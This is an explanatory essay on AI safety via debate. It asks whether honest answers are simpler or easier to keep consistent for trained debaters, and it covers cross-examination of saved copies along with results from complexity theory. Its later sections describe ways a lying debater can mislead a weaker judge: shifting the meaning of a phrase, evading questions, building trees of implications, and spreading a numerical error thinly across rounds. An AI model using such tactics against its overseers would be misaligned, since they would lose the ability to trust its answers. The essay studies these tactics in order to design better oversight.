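# Are honest answers simpler and more consistent for trained AI debaters to sustain?

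## What does it mean to say that honesty is easier for a trained debater?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions that people can't easily check. Two AI systems argue about the answer, a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and training reinforces the winning behavior. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They worried that ordinary training on human approval fails once a task is too hard for a person to evaluate, because the person may approve an answer with a flaw too subtle to notice. An opponent with an incentive to point out the flaw might help the judge notice it.

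Much of the hope for the method depends on honesty being, in some sense, easier for a debater. "Easier" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

### The debate game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from leaving the other's mistakes unchallenged.

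The two debaters are normally copies of one model with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model debates itself many times, much as the programs that mastered Go played against themselves, and the verdicts gradually change its policy, the rule stored in those weights that determines what it says. The debates exist to supply this training signal, so after training a user can take the model's opening answer without holding a debate. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a single win proves little, since it is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser played reasonably and raised the available criticisms.

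A short debate can settle a very large question because the debaters narrow it down. In this process, called recursion, the debate moves to one disputed sub-claim, then to a part of that, until what remains is small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below about a million. She also gives the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until, after about twenty rounds, a single number is left and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some adding and one easy test, and Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start. However, Bob has to know at every step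 which half is wrong.

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they present as a conjecture to be tested in each setting. If it holds, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) lays out the reasoning: judges automatically vote against a debater caught lying, and lies are easier to refute than truths in the limit of optimal debate, so optimal debaters never lie.

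The mathematics behind the proposal also concerns optimal play. Write H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 when the judge, given the question q and the statements x₀, x₁ and so on, rules for Alice. She has a guaranteed win exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when there is an opening statement such that, for every reply Bob could make, there is a further statement, and so on to the end, that gets her the verdict. If the judge works in polynomial time (roughly, a time that stays manageable as questions grow) and the number of turns is polynomial too, games of this form can decide every problem in the class PSPACE. Those are the problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge working alone decides only the class P, which most computer scientists believe to be much smaller. But "for every reply" includes Bob's best reply, and the theorem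 guarantees nothing if Bob fails to find it. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### Three meanings of "easier"

One meaning is that honest answers win more often (the winning claim). The simplicity claim is that training will find an honest policy sooner than a dishonest one, because the honest policy has a shorter description and neural-network training tends to find functions with short descriptions. The consistency claim is that honesty is easier to sustain, because a liar has to make each new statement fit the earlier ones, while an honest debater only reports what it already takes to be true. Cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved earlier copy of a debater, is meant to make it harder for a liar to stay consistent.

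These ideas are easy to conflate. CeSIA's *Debate*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, presents three claims as parts of one general expectation: the honest model finds a consistent story easier to maintain, telling the truth might reduce "cognitive load", and the honest model consistently performs better.

Honesty can win most debates without being simpler or easier to keep consistent. Suppose a debater answers only whether a given bridge can carry a loaded lorry, and most of the bridges can't. A liar can say "yes, it's safe" every time and repeat it when pressed, which is about the shortest rule possible and never leads to a contradiction. An honest debater has to work through spans and loads and keep many more figures straight. If the judge can look up the inspection reports, the honest debater still wins most of the debates.

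Now suppose the model has already computed the safe load for its own purposes. Honesty is then the simpler policy, because the model only has to report that number, while lying needs an extra rule for picking a number the judge will like. But the lie wins, because this judge likes high numbers and asks no follow-up questions. Without those questions, neither an honest debater nor a lying one has to do any extra work to stay consistent.

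If the judge asks twenty follow-up questions, an honest debater can take every answer from one calculation, while a liar has to invent twenty figures that agree. Honesty is certainly easier to sustain here, but the liar may do the extra work and still win because the judge finds its figures more reassuring. Training may even produce the lying policy first, if earlier training left the model so practised at telling people what they like to hear that lying requires a smaller change than honesty.

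The one experiment in the 2018 paper offers some support for the claim that honesty wins. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each image, which two debaters took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could fake a pixel. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could win with any wrong digit. Having to commit to one digit therefore lowered the liar's win rate by 14.5 percentage points, which hints at why consistency might matter. The experiment doesn't test the simplicity claim, because the debaters weren't trained. A search program with full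 access to the judge picked the pixels.

Honesty also seemed easier when people played a similar game. OpenAI's public account of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat and the judge doesn't. The honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, arguing for a dog, has to call it a blade of grass, and the honest player replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot. The honest player tended to win these informal games. To be fair to the liar, OpenAI's staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, since making up a detailed lie on the spot is hard for a person. Whether it is similarly hard for a language model is a separate question.

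### Honest and correct

An honest debater, as the term is used here, states what it believes, including how unsure it is, even if it turns out to be wrong. Most debate experiments can't distinguish honesty from correctness, because they use questions with an answer key and count whoever defends the wrong answer as the liar. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that a debater lies only if it disbelieves what it says. A debater that sincerely believes a falsehood doesn't have to hide its beliefs or keep a made-up story consistent, so it might argue as well as an opponent who is right.

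One study measured belief directly by asking four language models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, five times each and again in paraphrase. It kept the 145 questions on which every model's stance stayed the same after rewording. The models then debated these questions before a weaker model, and were more persuasive when arguing for their stated beliefs. Oddly, when another model compared arguments side by side, it rated those against the debater's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The persuasion result favours a version of the claim that honesty wins debates, one in which the advantage comes from sincerity. But the models were only prompted to debate, not trained to, and because the questions had no answer key, the result can't show that sincerity leads a judge to the truth.

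A debater can also bring about a correct verdict with accurate statements and still mislead, by choosing which accurate things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyze this for a protocol in which one debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation. When the opponent challenges a report, the verifier rejects it only if the error exceeds a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, the debater can adjust every number to convey information about something nobody asked about. Each adjustment conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and small adjustments don't change the verdict. A debater could therefore win with a well-supported claim and still do much that most people wouldn't call honest.

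### Who chooses the answer

In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues give this as one reason for optimism, because the rules don't require either debater to mislead the judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also let both debaters choose their answers freely in their mathematical model.

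Many experiments assign the sides instead. In CeSIA's chapter, one copy of a model argues that a new cancer drug works and another argues that it doesn't. Suppose the drug doesn't work. The copy assigned the false side would lose by conceding this, so it can earn a reward only by making the drug look effective. Both copies share their weights, so the same policy is trained to argue for both true and false claims. If the true side then wins 80% of the time, the judge is usually right, but this doesn't show that the policy has become honest, since it had no opportunity to be honest in half of its games.

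Irving and colleagues also assigned sides in the MNIST experiment. Their reason was that if the honest side beats every possible liar, honesty is the optimal strategy, and a debater trained to optimal play would adopt it. That seems right, but only if the debater is free to switch sides and training reaches the optimum.

Free choice has difficulties of its own. Two copies of one model will often give the same answer, which leaves them little to argue about, and a rule that pushes their answers apart forces someone to lie again. Nor does a free debater necessarily choose what it believes. Carro and colleagues let their models pick a side after describing a judge whose outlook clashed with the model's own stated view, and the models tended to pick the side that would suit the judge. (The real judge had instructions to be objective.)

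The opposing view is that training rewards a debater only for winning the verdict, so it should produce a persuasion-maximizing policy, one that says whatever is most likely to win, true or false. Truth then has an advantage only where the judge happens to reward it. Kovařík and Carey warn that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer on a question such as which immigration policy is better.

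### Optimal play and learned play

Kovařík and Carey define precisely what it means for honesty to win. They measure the distance between the winning answer and the truth, and call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always results in a distance of zero. In their simplest model, the world is a list of features, each argument truthfully reveals one feature, and the judge draws the correct inference from the features revealed. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the debate is truth-promoting, because either player could reveal everything relevant. If there are fewer rounds than relevant features, the debate can end on a wrong answer even though neither player has said anything false.

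Optimal play is a property of the game, and training may not reach it. In one possible failure that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. Separately, if the judge rewards complete honesty but treats a half-honest answer no better than a fluent lie, training has no gradual path to honesty. In one small trial with a model of about a billion parameters, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that the model did not learn the behaviour that the incentives favour at equilibrium.

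The gap could also favour honesty. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an online essay on the assumptions behind debate, contrasts the strong assumption that convincing dishonest replies sometimes don't exist with the weaker one that they are harder to find during training, even if they always exist. The weaker assumption would be enough for an honest debater to emerge in practice, but no theorem about optimal play can establish it.

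The best-known obstacle to the winning claim also comes from limited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call it the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion that contains a few faulty steps neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but, unlike Bob in the primes example, can't say which half contains the error. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the opponent has no better chance of finding the flaw than by guessing at random.

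## How does cross-examination penalise a lie?

OpenAI's researchers devised cross-examination to stop a dishonest debater from using a phrase in two senses and, when challenged, claiming to have meant whichever was safer. This was a cruder trick than the obfuscated arguments they ran into later. *Writeup*, an online account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their work in the second half of 2019, describes the problem and the remedy.

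### A phrase with two meanings

People stood in for the AI systems in these debates. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One player honestly defended the right answer, another defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge tried to identify the right one. The team wanted judges to succeed more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

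Free-form argument didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Liars ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one exchange about melting ice, the honest player asked whether the water level would stay the same if the iceberg's density varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the liar asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own.

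The team therefore imposed a structure. In each round, both players support their position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and object to parts of the other's argument. A player can concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round is entirely about one of the challenged objections. The team had no rule for choosing which one, so they cautiously let the liar choose. This structure makes it harder for a liar to change the subject. But 250 characters leaves little room to explain a concept that is new to the judge, and liars exploited the resulting vagueness.

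One puzzle involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice does sink lower, but a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the displacement stays the same. More ice is now below the waterline, but the bubble no longer takes up room there.

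The liar claims that the iceberg's displacement increases and that this makes the water spill over. If "the iceberg's displacement" means the space taken up by the ice alone, only the first claim is true. If it means the space taken up by the ice and air together, only the second is true. No single meaning makes both claims true, but the liar only has to defend one at a time. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when attacked.

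The honest player can explain to the judge that the meaning has shifted, but the explanation uses up scarce characters and is hard to follow, and in practice it didn't work reliably. The judge also can't rule against anyone who says something ambiguous, because honest players do so too. Barnes and colleagues found several more readings of the iceberg phrase, some of which depended on what "weight" means, and they expected more trouble with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

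### Questioning a saved copy

Cross-examination relies on copying the debater, which developers can do with an AI but not with a person. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. Later in the debate, the opponent can pick an earlier statement and write a question about it in up to 200 characters. The saved copy answers at similar length, without seeing anything that happened after the statement. The opponent can ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to use. It then quotes the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument of its own.

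Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so it takes up none of the judge's time until someone quotes from it. It is also easy to arrange with language models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that one can query the same model after removing earlier debate messages from its context, the text it reads before answering.

The saved copy's answers are useful because it lacks the current opponent's context. If the honest debater asks its current opponent what "displacement" means, the opponent can identify which part of the argument is under attack and choose a meaning to suit. The saved copy has no information about where the attack will come, so it can't do this.

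In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers both the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater would attack the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If the copy says both, the honest debater would attack the premise, because the air escapes rather than sinking lower in the water. If the liar later switches to the other meaning, the honest debater would show the judge the copy's answer.

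A lying debater must therefore either commit to one meaning in advance, which exposes the false part of its argument, or answer inconsistently, which lets the opponent show the judge a contradiction. Either way, it loses the debate. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so the judge should rule against a debater when there is convincing evidence that it has lied.

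This procedure does not detect lying directly. A liar that sticks to one story never contradicts itself, so it loses only if the opponent finds the false part and the judge recognises it as false. Cross-examination makes such a liar easier to refute because its story does not change. A contradiction hurts a liar that changes its story, but it might also hurt an honest debater whose copies disagree because it is unsure.

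Barnes and colleagues also give a small, easily checked example with prime numbers. A liar claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The liar says that five of its nine are no greater than 10, and the honest debater objects that only four are. The liar defends the five by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The first count is correct. The second is correct only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, in which case the liar has counted 5 twice.

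Before deciding what to attack, the honest debater asks a copy of the liar to define "between 5 and 10" using inequality signs. The copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". The two ranges now fit together without overlapping, but the second contains only one prime, 7, so the honest debater objects to the count of two, which the judge can check. If the copy had included 5, that count would have been right and the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

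A single question is enough here. Barnes and colleagues hope that cross-examination also works when an argument contains more ambiguity than the debaters could clear up within the debate. They reason that a debater that might be questioned about anything has to settle the details of its whole argument at the start. They call this reasoning "hand-wavy", but they can spell it out for one idealised kind of argument.

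### A computation too large to write down

In this example, a computer runs for 2ⁿ steps, or about a trillion if n is 40. Its state, meaning the full contents of its memory at a given moment, is too long to fit into the debate. The liar falsely claims that the computer ends in state C, and names a starting state A and a halfway state B. The debaters then look for the error by repeatedly halving the computation, as they did with the primes.

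The first halving causes no trouble. Only one halfway state follows from A, and only one leads to C. Since the liar's claim is false, these two states differ in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1). The honest debater asks the liar for that bit and learns from the answer which half to attack.

After another halving, the liar has described the states at the beginning, middle and end of the stretch of computation under debate only vaguely. Exponentially many versions of the middle may fit some version of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater can't find which half contains the error with any manageable number of questions, because the liar can keep adjusting the details.

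Now suppose the honest debater has a copy of the liar, saved at the start, and can ask it for any bit of any state. Let Sₖ[i] be the answer the copy gives more than half the time about bit i of state k, assuming there is such an answer for every bit. Together, these answers form a complete but unwritten account of the computation. The account ends in a false state, so at least one of its steps is wrong. The honest debater keeps choosing the half with the error until only one wrong step remains, from state j to state j+1.

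A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the liar states the bits as they appear in Sⱼ and Sⱼ₊₁, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the liar changes a bit to hide the error, the honest debater asks the copy from the start about that bit. The copy contradicts the liar more than half the time. If its answers are independent, ten attempts will produce at least one contradiction more than 99.9% of the time.

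This idea underlies a theoretical gain that Barnes and colleagues claim for cross-examination. Ordinary debate can settle the problems in PSPACE, which need only a manageable amount of memory. It can't go further, because a computer could work out the winner of any debate by trying each possible statement in turn and backtracking, which takes only about as much memory as the transcript. With cross-examination, they argue, debate can settle every problem in NEXP. A "yes" answer to one of these problems has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof's length and the time needed to check it may both be exponential. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and theorists generally believe it is larger.

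The saved copy can stand in for such an enormous proof because its possible answers together contain every line, though the judge sees only the few in dispute. The proof of the result is in a separate document. At least one reader of the write-up found that document hard to parse and asked for the result to be stated in the standard terms of complexity theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later credited Barnes and Christiano with the extension to NEXP.

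### What the result assumes

The honest debater can ask only a few questions about a computation with a trillion steps, so it must already know how the copy would answer the rest. Barnes and colleagues assume it does, because the debaters are copies of each other and each knows everything the other knows. One reader objected that identical debaters might still spend their effort differently, like two copies of a person racing to solve separate puzzles. Someone replied that the debaters could share their internal activations as well as their weights, but acknowledged being fairly unsure about such details.

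The argument also works only if the saved copy is cut off from the later debate. If the copy could learn which half was under attack, or coordinate with the current debater, it could adjust its answer as the liar does without cross-examination. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formal definition therefore requires the copies to be independent and unable to communicate.

The least realistic assumption is unlimited computing power. To find the wrong step, the honest debater has to know what every state should be. Barnes and Christiano concluded in December 2020 that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof short enough to write out and check efficiently using some randomness. A reader asked whether each debater could instead write out its full argument at the start and let the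 opponent quote from it. They replied that this works for arguments short enough to write down, but also reaches only MA. So for realistic debaters, a saved copy doesn't seem to extend debate to harder questions than a complete written argument would.

Cross-examination can still save the judge a lot of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a computation of T steps that sometimes relies on human judgement, such as a literature review where someone must decide which studies have serious flaws. One debater writes out the entire computation, the other names the place where it sees a mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the computation is, and the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T. Cross-examination keeps the judge's time in this protocol from growing with the amount of memory the computation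 uses, so that it depends instead on the length of a single query and, very weakly, on T.

In this version, the honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. But the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole computation itself, in steps that a person could check. The theorem doesn't cover a model that reaches the right answer by a shortcut and can't write out the steps.

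(A later theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), also uses the word "cross-examination", but for a procedure in which one debater carries out a computation and the other accepts it or points to an error. Its definition doesn't involve saved copies, and its result concerns a class related to PSPACE.)

### Evasion and unstable play

The dilemma assumes the liar gives a definite answer. A copy asked whether a claim is true might instead say that the question is badly framed and that the claim is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues think this should stop the liar from using the claim, since the honest debater can quote the evasive answer as soon as the liar relies on the claim. They also hope the honest debater can rephrase its question and, if the copy still avoids answering, show the judge that the copy is being unhelpful. However, they think some mixture of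 evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

Barnes and colleagues also worry that the game may have no equilibrium. A liar benefits from being unpredictable to the opponent deciding where to attack, but it also has to agree with its own saved copies. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of one another, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and neither team can coordinate in secret.

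If a team decides to play rock, its opponents can predict this and both play paper. If the players choose at random instead, teammates make the same move only a third of the time. Opponents who both play rock would then win seven games in nine and lose only one. Any plan a team adopts has a counter-plan that does better against it, so play never settles down. (Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if all four players choose separately, but here one policy chooses for both members of a team.)

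The teams lack a shared source of randomness. The lecture notes *Computational Game Solving* (2021) explain that teammates who can see the same signal, such as a clock, can use it to make the same random choice without talking to each other. This would solve the problem only if the other team couldn't use the signal to predict the move, which is impossible when the debaters know everything about each other.

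Barnes and colleagues expected that this might make training strange or unstable. The original hope for debate was that both debaters would be honest at every equilibrium, but if the game has no equilibrium, it is unclear what training would settle on, or whether it would settle at all. The instability seems to come mainly from the liar, since an honest debater can defend either half of a true account and has less to gain from being unpredictable.

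### People standing in for copies

The researchers couldn't save copies of their human players, so they looked for rules that would create similar incentives. One rule relied on good faith. If a player answered a question in a way the opponent hadn't expected, both went back to that round, the player confirmed the answer, and they replayed the debate from there. A player who was losing could abuse this by going back again and again.

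Another idea was to give each debater a teammate who waits outside the room. If a debater suspects that their opponent has changed an answer to suit the debate, the opponent's teammate comes in, reads only as far as the original statement, and answers the same question. The suspicious debater's teammate then reads the whole debate and tries to guess which answer came from the opponent's teammate. A correct guess wins the debate. The researchers hadn't tested this, and a reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any side with less than an even chance of winning should demand a guess immediately. Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler version in which the absent teammate comes in and answers the questions, which encourages debaters to leave clear notes about what they mean.

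Barnes and colleagues report no accuracy rate for debates with or without cross-examination, and the 90% figure was a target. They say that the method "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. They first planned to collect many verdicts from online workers and compare them with two baselines, the judges' accuracy before they saw any argument and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. They switched to quick trials, mostly among themselves, in which they looked for failures and changed the rules.

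Barnes told Filan in 2021 that saved copies had made the approach feel much more promising, because they force a debater to keep its story consistent. But she also said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done. The players had fixed roles and nobody trained a model, so the trials can't show whether penalising inconsistency makes training favour honesty.

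## How much of a false story must a liar keep consistent?

Most lies require much less than a complete false model of the world, and some require the liar to keep almost nothing consistent. This matters for cross-examination, which depends on the idea that a liar has a lot to keep straight. The strongest version of that idea holds that a liar needs a complete false model, because facts are connected and the opponent might ask about any of them, while an honest debater can use the model it already has. If that were right, honesty would have a large advantage in any long debate.

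### What a liar has to remember

Some liars have a full false account. In the trillion-step computation that Barnes and colleagues describe, the liar's saved copy would contain a definite value for every bit of every state, and together those values would describe a computation that never happened. A spy who has memorised a false birthplace, a school and the neighbours' names is in a similar position. The more questions people might ask, the more the spy has to memorise.

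A short rule can keep a false story just as consistent. Barnes and colleagues also imagine a debate about whether any string of 0s and 1s passes a certain test. The honest debater has an indirect argument that such a string exists, but doesn't know which one. The liar says there is none. Asked about just the strings that begin with 0, or just those that begin with 1, it again says that none passes. The liar only has to keep answering "no", which it can do forever without contradicting itself. If exactly one string of 40 digits passes, an opponent who keeps choosing half of the remaining strings at random will find it less than once in a trillion debates.

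Most everyday lies change one claim in a true account and adjust the related claims to fit. Suppose a man who spent the afternoon at the races says he was at the library. He has to invent a book and explain the mud on his shoes, but he can tell the truth about the weather, the bus routes and his family. This is still more work than honesty, because before each answer he has to consider whether it depends on where he was. The amount of extra work depends on how many of the questions involve the lie.

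A liar may not need to settle on a story beforehand. One reader of Barnes and colleagues' write-up described a word-guessing game in which the player who should have a word in mind switches to another whenever the guesser gets close. The new word only has to fit the answers given so far. Cross-examination is a good defence against this trick, because a copy of the player saved earlier in the game will probably name a different word.

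The guessing game shows why we should distinguish local from global consistency. A debater is locally consistent if the answers it gives in one debate could all be true together. It is globally consistent if all the answers it would give to every possible question could be true together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, someone makes three claims about height: Jane is taller than Martha, who is taller than Karen, who in turn is taller than Jane. Any two of these claims could be true together, but all three can't. With a circle of a thousand people, any 999 claims could be true together, so a judge who hears twenty of them has no grounds for objecting. Debates are short by design, so a judge can check only local consistency unless the opponent knows which questions would expose a contradiction.

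### Isolated and connected facts

Someone who lies about the colour of an umbrella a stranger carried ten years ago doesn't have to lie about anything else. A lie about the year a railway bridge opened is harder to maintain, because it conflicts with timetables, newspapers, dated photographs and the day the ferry stopped running.

Even so, the liar can always explain away contrary evidence. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one changes enough of one's other beliefs. A person can dismiss even a plain observation as a hallucination. The liar can likewise say that the newspaper misprinted the date and someone mislabelled the photographs.

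Quine was writing about scientific belief, and his claim was about what is possible, regardless of effort. If he is right, no amount of questioning guarantees a contradiction, though it may make the lie very laborious to maintain. He also thought that people normally change their beliefs as little as they can. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street gives up the belief that there are some, along with a few related beliefs, but keeps their beliefs about physics. Quine later regretted stating his view so strongly, and instead described clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable. A liar who has to adjust only one such cluster doesn't need a false model of everything.

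The Elm Street example also suggests that the difficulty of sustaining a lie depends on how many connected facts the opponent can identify and the judge can check, rather than on the total number of connections. Anyone can expose a lie about the houses by going to look, even though the lie requires few adjustments. A lie about the pressure inside a star conflicts with much of physics, but an ordinary judge can check almost none of it.

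Each adjustment can also make the story less believable. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, recounts a detective story that philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used to make this point. The evidence points to Mr Dunnit, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time of the murder. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. The account now fits together better, but it is less likely to be entirely true because it contains an extra claim.

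Olsson objects that Klein and Warfield ignore the evidence for the twin, and that this evidence could make the longer account more credible. A liar who makes up a twin has no such evidence, so the objection doesn't help the liar. An attentive judge who can tell which claims are far-fetched should become suspicious after a few such inventions.

### Does a consistent story deserve belief?

Suppose the liar manages never to contradict itself. Philosophers have long argued about what such consistency is worth in debates over coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. An old objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent set that conflicts with it. Olsson remarks that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality.

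Coherence between separate witnesses' accounts seems to be some evidence that they are true. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because false witnesses could have told many different stories and would be unlikely to pick the same one. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that this works even if each report, taken alone, has no credibility.

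Probability theory favours Lewis. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. If the witnesses don't influence each other, the odds on A after both reports are

P(A | E₁, E₂) / P(¬A | E₁, E₂) = [P(A) / P(¬A)] × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | ¬A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | ¬A)].

The first bracket gives the odds before anyone spoke. Each of the others is the probability that a witness makes the report if A is true, divided by the probability that the witness makes it if A is false. A worthless witness is equally likely to make the report either way, so the bracket equals 1, and any number of worthless witnesses leaves the odds unchanged. But if each of ten witnesses is one and a half times as likely to assert A when it is true, their agreement raises a 1% probability to about 37%.

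Lewis's argument requires witnesses whose errors would differ, but a single policy produces all of a debater's answers. A consistent liar that has asserted A will keep asserting it whether or not it is true, so repetition adds almost no evidence for A. Agreement among saved copies of the debater likewise shows only that the policy answers consistently.

Later results further weaken the link between coherence and truth, even for independent witnesses who are each somewhat reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no numerical measure of coherence always gives the higher score to the set of reports that is more likely to be true, other things being equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their proof uses two sets of three claims. One set is more probable when the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other when they are more reliable, so a measure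 that ranks either set higher is wrong at some level of reliability. Olsson reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Against Coherence* (2005).

These theorems rule out a general guarantee that a more coherent story is more probable, but coherence could still be a useful sign much of the time. In computer simulations by the philosopher Staffan Angere, the more coherent set of statements was usually also the more probable one under almost all of the established measures of coherence. The theorems also don't show how hard it is to lie consistently. For a judge, they mean that a liar's consistency doesn't prove its story, and by the witness argument, one source agreeing with itself is hardly even evidence. But if two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false. Cross-examination relies only on finding such contradictions, so it gives the judge very little to go on if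 the liar never contradicts itself and the opponent can't find the false claim.

### One false claim in 1,024

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that some lies are easier than others, so debaters may still benefit from lying in some cases. A debater who can choose its answer can look for a false one that involves few checkable facts. A debater assigned a side can still choose how to argue for it. Barnes and Christiano use a construction in formal logic to show how much freedom this leaves.

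To defend a false claim F, a liar picks another claim, A, that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts both A and "A implies F". In formal logic, an "implies" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the implication is false if A is true, and true if A is false. Either way, exactly one of the two assertions is false. The honest debater knows this but has to guess which one.

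The liar then splits each half again. To defend A, it picks an unsettled claim B and asserts "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". Together these do yield A. It defends "A implies F" in the same way, with an unsettled claim C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false:

| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B ⇒ A | A is false and B is true |
| (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | A is false and B is false |
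| C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is true |
| (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | A is true and C is false |

If A, B and C are like independent coin tosses, each of the four claims has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After d rounds of splitting there are 2ᵈ claims, still with only one of them false. A debate follows a single path down this tree. At depth 10 there are 1,024 claims, so an opponent who guesses at each fork reaches the false one in one debate out of 1,024 on average. The opponent would need about 710 debates to have an even chance of catching the liar at least once.

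The liar's claims in this tree never contradict one another, because if A and F were both true, every claim at the bottom would be true as well, however many times the liar had split the argument. The claims conflict only with the facts, at a point neither debater can find. The liar just affirms whichever claim the debate has reached, so it has no false model to maintain.

The liar believes nearly everything it says at the bottom of the tree, giving each of those claims a probability of about 99.9%. It is dishonest in defending F and in sounding sure about claims such as A when it isn't. For almost all of its final claims, then, the liar can report what it believes, which was supposed to be the honest debater's advantage.

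Barnes and Christiano describe how to do this in ordinary language. The liar looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and help the liar's case if the judge accepts it. The liar argues for it, then repeats the procedure. Eventually the liar either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make its answer easy to support.

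### A large error in small pieces

Barnes and colleagues' counting example produces the same effect with numbers. Two debaters debate how many numbers in a very large range have some property. They can count small ranges exactly. For larger ones, they usually have only a rule of thumb, which is right on average but somewhat inaccurate. Here, both also happen to know the true total.

Suppose the true total is 50,000 and the liar claims 51,000. It has to give a figure for each half of the range. Its rule of thumb gives estimates of 24,900 and 25,200, which add up to 50,100, 900 short of its claim. It adds 450 to each estimate and states 25,350 and 25,650. These figures add up to 51,000 and are on average 500 too high. The honest debater can't tell which half to attack, because the rule of thumb is too rough to show where the error is.

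The debaters move to one half, and the liar splits the error again. The average error falls from 500 to 250, then to 125, and after ten halvings the original error of 1,000 averages about 1. After twenty, the average is about a thousandth, so when the honest debater reaches a range small enough for both sides to count, the liar's figure for it is usually right.

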